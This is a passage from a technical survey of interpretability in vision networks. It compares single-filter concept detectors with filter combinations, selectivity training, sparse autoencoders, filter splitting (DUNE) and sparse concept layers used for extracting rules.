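2. Keep only the contents of this box, replace the rest of the image with noise, and check that the condition is still on.
3. Repeat this for other images, and ask people to outline and name what the boxes have in common.

The first step shows that the region is necessary for the condition, and the second shows that it is sufficient. This is stronger evidence than high overlap with an annotated object, because a region can overlap with a bathtub without the bathtub causing the response.

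The tests confirmed that one filter can respond to several concepts. One condition in ResNet-50 turned off when the researchers hid a fox's ears and also when they hid the top of a church, perhaps because both are triangular. Another depended on both the tail and the paws of a squirrel. Conversely, two conditions responded to a fox's ears.

One of the fox-ear conditions stayed on wherever the ears were moved within the image, but the squirrel's tail condition turned off when the tail was moved from its usual place. "Squirrel's tail" is therefore an incomplete label, since the filter also depends on the tail's position. In the church and squirrel examples, the condition ranked most important to the class responded to the whole object, and hiding any single part did not turn it off, so it was closer to a class detector than to a part detector.

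Geng and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how many of the nearly 2,000 usable conditions in ResNet-50 have a clear meaning. Their image tests also measure only the condition, not the network's answer, so they cover just the first column of the bathtub table.

In a separate experiment, the researchers did track the network's answer, altering images until it made a mistake. After tiny changes calculated to fool it, the network labeled a picture of a jay as "tray". Two of the three original conditions were still on, including one for birds' beaks, but two new ones had also turned on. A filter can therefore respond correctly to its concept while other filters lead the network to the wrong answer. In 623 of 1,000 such attacks on ResNet-50, the researchers attribute the mistake to new conditions turning on, and in the rest to the original ones turning off.

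VisionLogic's rules are also much longer than NeSyFOLD's and less faithful to the network, although its task was far harder, with 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, the rules used an average of 9 conditions to explain an image and 567 to describe a class, and they agreed with the network on 62% of images. The highest agreement among the four networks tested was 72%.

The same image tests would be much easier to apply to a small rule set. After Elite BackProp, NeSyFOLD's rules for three rooms contain only eight filters, so a researcher could test all of them, starting with the two "wall" filters that are supposed to indicate a bathroom.

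## Deciding whether a single filter is the right unit

All the training methods and tests so far assume that a single filter can have a meaning. The main objection is that a concept may correspond to a pattern of activity across many filters, each of which is also part of other patterns. In that case, no single filter would represent the concept, and training each filter to respond to only one concept could reduce accuracy.

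### One filter against a weighted combination

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a combination of filters detects a concept than one filter does. They mostly used an ordinary AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with the annotated Broden images from Network Dissection. For each of the 682 concepts with marked regions, they chose the filter whose active region overlapped most with the concept on the training images. They also trained a combination of all the filters in the layer. Let $s_k$ be 1 in a cell where filter $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The combination marks the cell as part of the concept if

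$$\sum_k w_k s_k > 0,$$

where the weights $w_k$ are learned separately for each concept. For "dog", a muzzle filter might get a weight of 2, a fur filter 1 and a wheel filter −3. A cell where the muzzle and fur filters are on then scores 3 and counts as dog, while a cell with fur and wheels scores −2 and doesn't.

A second task used a weighted sum of the filters' average activations to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single filter on new images.

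| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's region | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detecting the concept in an image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

Combinations of filters marked some colours up to four times as well as the best single filter. They typically did two to four times as well across several networks trained with class labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without labels. Most of the concepts on which combinations did worse than the best single filter had few training images or covered less than 1% of the picture.

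The number of filters needed depended on the concept and the task. In the fifth layer, which has 256 filters, marking the region a concept occupies worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image took about 15 filters for scenes and up to 50 for most other types of concept.

Both comparisons are somewhat biased towards combinations. As in Network Dissection, the 0.5% threshold limits how well a single filter can score on large concepts, whereas a combination can join the regions of many filters. This may explain part of the gain for colours. In the detection task, the single filter was the one with the largest weight in the full combination, which isn't necessarily the best filter on its own. Still, these biases are unlikely to explain such a consistent advantage.

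Fong and Vedaldi also found that about 15% of first-layer filters were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the region task. This is weaker evidence of mixing than it seems, because that layer had only about one filter for every 11 concepts, so the average filter had to be the best choice for about 11. The best filter for a concept may also be a poor detector of it. One fifth-layer filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person could reasonably call a single concept.

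The best filter often missed its concept completely, which is a more serious problem for rules. In many pictures of dogs, the region marked by the best "dog" filter didn't overlap with the dog, often because none of the filter's values reached the threshold. A rule that treats "off" as "no dog" would be wrong on such images, although a lower threshold would help.

These results come from ordinary networks, so they don't rule out training a network to represent a concept in one filter. A direct test, which nobody seems to have done, would be to repeat the comparison between the best single filter and the best combination before and after Elite BackProp. If the penalty works as intended, the single filter should come closer to matching the combination.

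### Why a layer may mix concepts

Fong and Vedaldi give a counting argument for why concepts are spread over filters. A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene. With one concept per filter, 512 filters can represent 512 concepts, but if each concept activates a pair of filters, there are 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 possible pairs.

The drawback is that concepts have to share filters. Suppose wheels turn on filters A and B, fur turns on C and D, grass turns on A and C, and sky turns on B and D. Filter A then responds to both wheels and grass. A picture of a wheel next to fur turns on all four filters, and so does a picture of grass under a sky. The code is therefore reliable only if few of these concepts appear together. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses the usual name for this arrangement, superposition,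 in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons because only a few concepts are active at a time.

Mixing concepts in one filter lowers the classification loss if detecting the extra concept helps to classify many images and the resulting confusion affects only a few. However, a mixed filter does not always mean that the layer is short of space. The same paper points out that neurons can become mixed by accident, even in a network with random weights.

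The argument is also weak when a task is small. Distinguishing three kinds of road doesn't require more than 512 concepts, and Kasioumis and colleagues found that most of the 512 filters in their layer weren't needed. Any mixing in those filters probably came from the network's earlier training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Further training on roads can remove concepts that no longer help, which leaves enough filters for the rest.

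### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested directly whether networks need class-selective filters. For each filter, they took the average activation $\mu_{\max}$ on the class with the strongest response and the average activation $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ on all other classes. The selectivity index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

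The selectivity index is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. A filter that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The training loss was the cross-entropy minus $\alpha$ times the average index over all convolutional layers, so training encourages selectivity when $\alpha$ is positive and discourages it when $\alpha$ is negative.

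They trained each network 20 times per setting. The tasks were Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, and CIFAR-10.

| Network and task | Ordinary selectivity | Lowered to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | Not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
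| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

Raising selectivity did much more harm. Accuracy fell significantly in all three networks even at the weakest setting. On Tiny ImageNet, it dropped from 51.6% to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations for this drop in accuracy. In ResNet20, the pressure for selectivity left some filters permanently at zero, but accuracy remained low even with a version of ReLU that prevents this. Extreme sparsity wasn't the cause either, because most filters still responded to over 80% of images when accuracy had already fallen by about five points.

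To check whether the networks trained for low selectivity had merely moved it from single filters to combinations of filters, they also searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest selectivity. On average, this maximum fell as the pressure against selectivity increased, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Combinations of filters in those layers, which matter most for rule extraction, may have remained about as selective as before.

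### Why concept training may still cost little accuracy

Class selectivity isn't the same as responding to one concept, which partly reconciles these results with the experiments in which Elite BackProp and several other methods reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. Suppose a tree filter has an average activation of 3 on forest roads, 3 on streets and 0 on highways. Its selectivity index is (3 − 1.5)/(3 + 1.5) = 0.33, so training for a higher index would push it to stop responding to either forest roads or streets. The top-K penalty doesn't penalize the filter if it ranks in the top K for both.

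The number of classes matters too. With 200 classes, a layer can't reserve many filters for each one, so filters for shared features are particularly valuable. But this can't be the whole explanation, since selectivity also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Liang and colleagues' gates and PICNN made filters more class-selective on the same dataset without noticeably reducing accuracy.

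The methods also differ in which layers they push towards selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos applied the pressure to all convolutional layers, including early ones that detect edges and colours useful for every class. Elite BackProp normally penalises only the last convolutional layer, which may be less harmful. But when Leavitt and Morcos encouraged selectivity only in the last three layers, accuracy still fell immediately in both networks they tested.

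Pretraining probably helps as well. Kasioumis and colleagues used pretrained weights and a very low learning rate, so the early layers could keep most of what they had learned. Leavitt and Morcos started training their ResNets at a learning rate of 0.1, which is 100,000 times higher, so pressure for selectivity could shape the whole network from the beginning.

Kasioumis and colleagues were also less likely to find a loss of accuracy because they picked K and $\lambda$ mainly by validation accuracy, which excludes settings that do serious harm, whereas Leavitt and Morcos report the whole range. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers would need to train Elite BackProp from random weights on a task with hundreds of classes, at several penalty strengths.

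### Concepts as directions

If a concept is spread over several filters, one can leave the network unchanged and give the concept's name to the combination of filters. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned one weight per filter, and they treat the list of weights as a direction in the space of activations. A single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Directions also show which concepts the network represents similarly. In the fifth layer, the direction for "dog" was closest to those for "cat" and "horse", with cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73. Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" gave a direction closest to "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17, so this example is not very convincing.

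The two views partly agree. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, filters that marked the concept well on their own tended to get larger weights in the combination. A user can therefore start with the combination and then check whether one or two filters account for most of its performance.

Finding a direction for a concept requires labelled examples of it, so this method can find only concepts that someone has listed. A successful direction shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it, so ablation tests are as necessary for directions as they are for filters.

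### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a list of concepts. It is a small network that takes the activations $v$ of one layer, turns them into a longer list $z$ of which most entries are zero, and reconstructs the original activations from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The simplest version minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the entries of $z$,

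$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a new unit that someone can try to name, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Only the autoencoder is trained, so the original network's weights do not change.

Suppose a layer has two filters, and the autoencoder has units for cars, cats and boats with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Activations of (1.4, 1.4) could mean a boat with strength 2, or a car and a cat with strength 1.4 each. The penalty is 2 for the boat and 2.8 for the car and cat, so the autoencoder activates the boat unit. This is correct if cars and cats rarely appear together, but a picture that shows both will be encoded as a boat.

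Pach and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images with captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), they score each unit by how similar its activating images are, according to another network. Each pair of images counts in proportion to how strongly both activate the unit. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. A unit active on 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, so the reported scores must come from a proper weighted average.)

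The best original neuron in each layer examined scored 0.01. The best autoencoder unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder had as many units as the layer, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. At equal width, about 90% of the autoencoder's units scored higher than the original neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend only on having more units.

However, the gap probably exaggerates the difference. The score rescales each neuron's values to between 0 and 1, so if a neuron's values range from −5 to 5, an image with the value 0 gets a weight of 0.5. In a large collection, such images outweigh the few with strong responses, and the neuron's score approaches the average similarity of random images. A sparse unit avoids this because it is zero on most images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), whose tests include a convolutional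 network, examines another weakness, the score's dependence on the network used to compare the images.

People's judgements support the score when two units' scores are far apart. In 1,000 questions, participants picked the higher-scoring unit's images as the more focused set 79% of the time. The figure was 93.5% when the scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

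Sparse units also leave out some of the information in the layer's activations. The autoencoder reproduced 31.3% of the variance in the activations with one active unit per image, 66.8% with about 20, and 74.9% with 50. The missing information could matter to the network's decision, and an explanation based on these units would omit it.

Some evidence indicates that the units affect the output. Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images. When they raised the value of a "pencil" unit, LLaVA wrote about pencils even though the picture was plain white. In a test of 1,000 units, the answers became more similar to the images that activate the chosen unit.

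For convolutional networks, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a test with 16,384 units on a ResNet-18. Giving more weight in the loss to activations that were already easy to interpret made the units more consistent. But consistency was measured as the share of a unit's top images that belong to the same class, so a unit for a whole class would score higher than one for a part shared by several classes.

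More recent work casts doubt on the usual measures of sparsity, reconstruction and similarity. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a prediction test from language models. A language model is used to infer a unit's concept from descriptions of image patches and the unit's activations. A language model then uses this concept to predict the unit's activations on other patches, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. The usual measures didn't correlate with this score or with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these measures alone is enough to verify that a unit is interpretable. They also cite several studies that found autoencoder units to be unstable or unreliable.

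### Splitting a mixed filter without changing the network

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids the reconstruction error. The method takes a filter's strongest responses and calculates how much each filter in the previous layer contributed to them. It sorts these contributions into clusters, treats the clusters as concepts, and divides the filter's weights among new subunits.

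For example, a filter that responds to clocks and cauliflowers might have weights of 3, 2 and 1 for earlier filters that detect dials, leaves and edges. One subunit gets the weights 3, 0 and 0.5, and the other gets 0, 2 and 0.5. If a clock activates the dial and edge filters with strength 1, the subunits respond with 3.5 and 0.5. Their sum is 4, which is what the original filter would produce, so the network's answers don't change.

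Unlike the earlier splitting method of Hesse and colleagues, DUNE doesn't need labels. In Bağcı and colleagues' tests, it matched or outperformed other methods on measures of how coherent a unit is. But DUNE forms its clusters from the strongest responses, so a concept that produces only weaker ones can remain mixed in. Like Hesse and colleagues' method, it can't separate concepts that reach the filter through the same earlier filters.

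### A sparse layer that replaces the classifier

Padalkar and Gupta borrow the idea of sparse units for the layer that replaces their vision transformer's classifier. This layer turns the 768 numbers that summarise an image into 128 outputs, and after training the program rounds each output to "on" or "off". The extracted rules then classify the image, so there is no separate final layer for them to approximate.

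Only one of their three losses, the contrastive loss, uses the class labels. For an image $i$ with output vector $z_i$, rescaled to length 1, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where $P_i$ contains the other images of the same class in the batch and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The loss doesn't reward a neuron for detecting a part that several classes share.

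| Task | Ordinary transformer, accuracy | Rules, accuracy | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98 | 99 | 3 |
| 5 rooms | 90 | 98 | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76 | 94 | 14 |
| Roads A | 97 | 99 | 3 |
| Roads B | 91 | 98 | 5 |
| 43 signs | 99 | 98 | 51 |

The 18-point gain on ten rooms is surprisingly large. Padalkar and Gupta credit the combination of losses, but they don't report what happens when one of them is removed. The gain also means that the rules and the ordinary transformer disagree on at least 18% of these images, so the rules can explain only the new system.

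The rules have little more than one condition per class, so many of the neurons probably detect whole classes. The labels support this. In one rule set for three rooms, the first rule classifies an image as a bedroom if the "shower screen" neuron is off. Kitchens don't have shower screens either, so the rule can work only if this neuron is also on for kitchens. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some labels are misleading and that some neurons respond to mixed features.

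### What each choice needs and gives

Retraining can't explain a network that is already in use, because it produces a different network. Directions in activation space are better for checking for known concepts, and sparse autoencoders are better when it isn't clear what to look for. For a new classifier with a handful of classes, training each filter to respond to a single concept is still reasonable, since there are enough filters for the concepts and the resulting rules are short. The case for doing so is much weaker with hundreds of classes.

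| Choice | Access to training | Labels | Accuracy | What the explanation concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | Required | Classes | Little or no loss on small tasks | The retrained network |
| Directions across filters | Not needed, only activations | Examples of each concept | Unchanged | The original network, if it uses the direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Not needed, only activations | None for training | Unchanged unless the reconstruction replaces the activations | The part of the original activations that it reconstructs |
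| DUNE | Not needed, but the weights are | None for splitting | Unchanged | The original network, with its filters split |
| Sparse concept layer | Required | Classes, plus marked regions for automatic names | −1 to +18 points on seven tasks | The new network and its rules |
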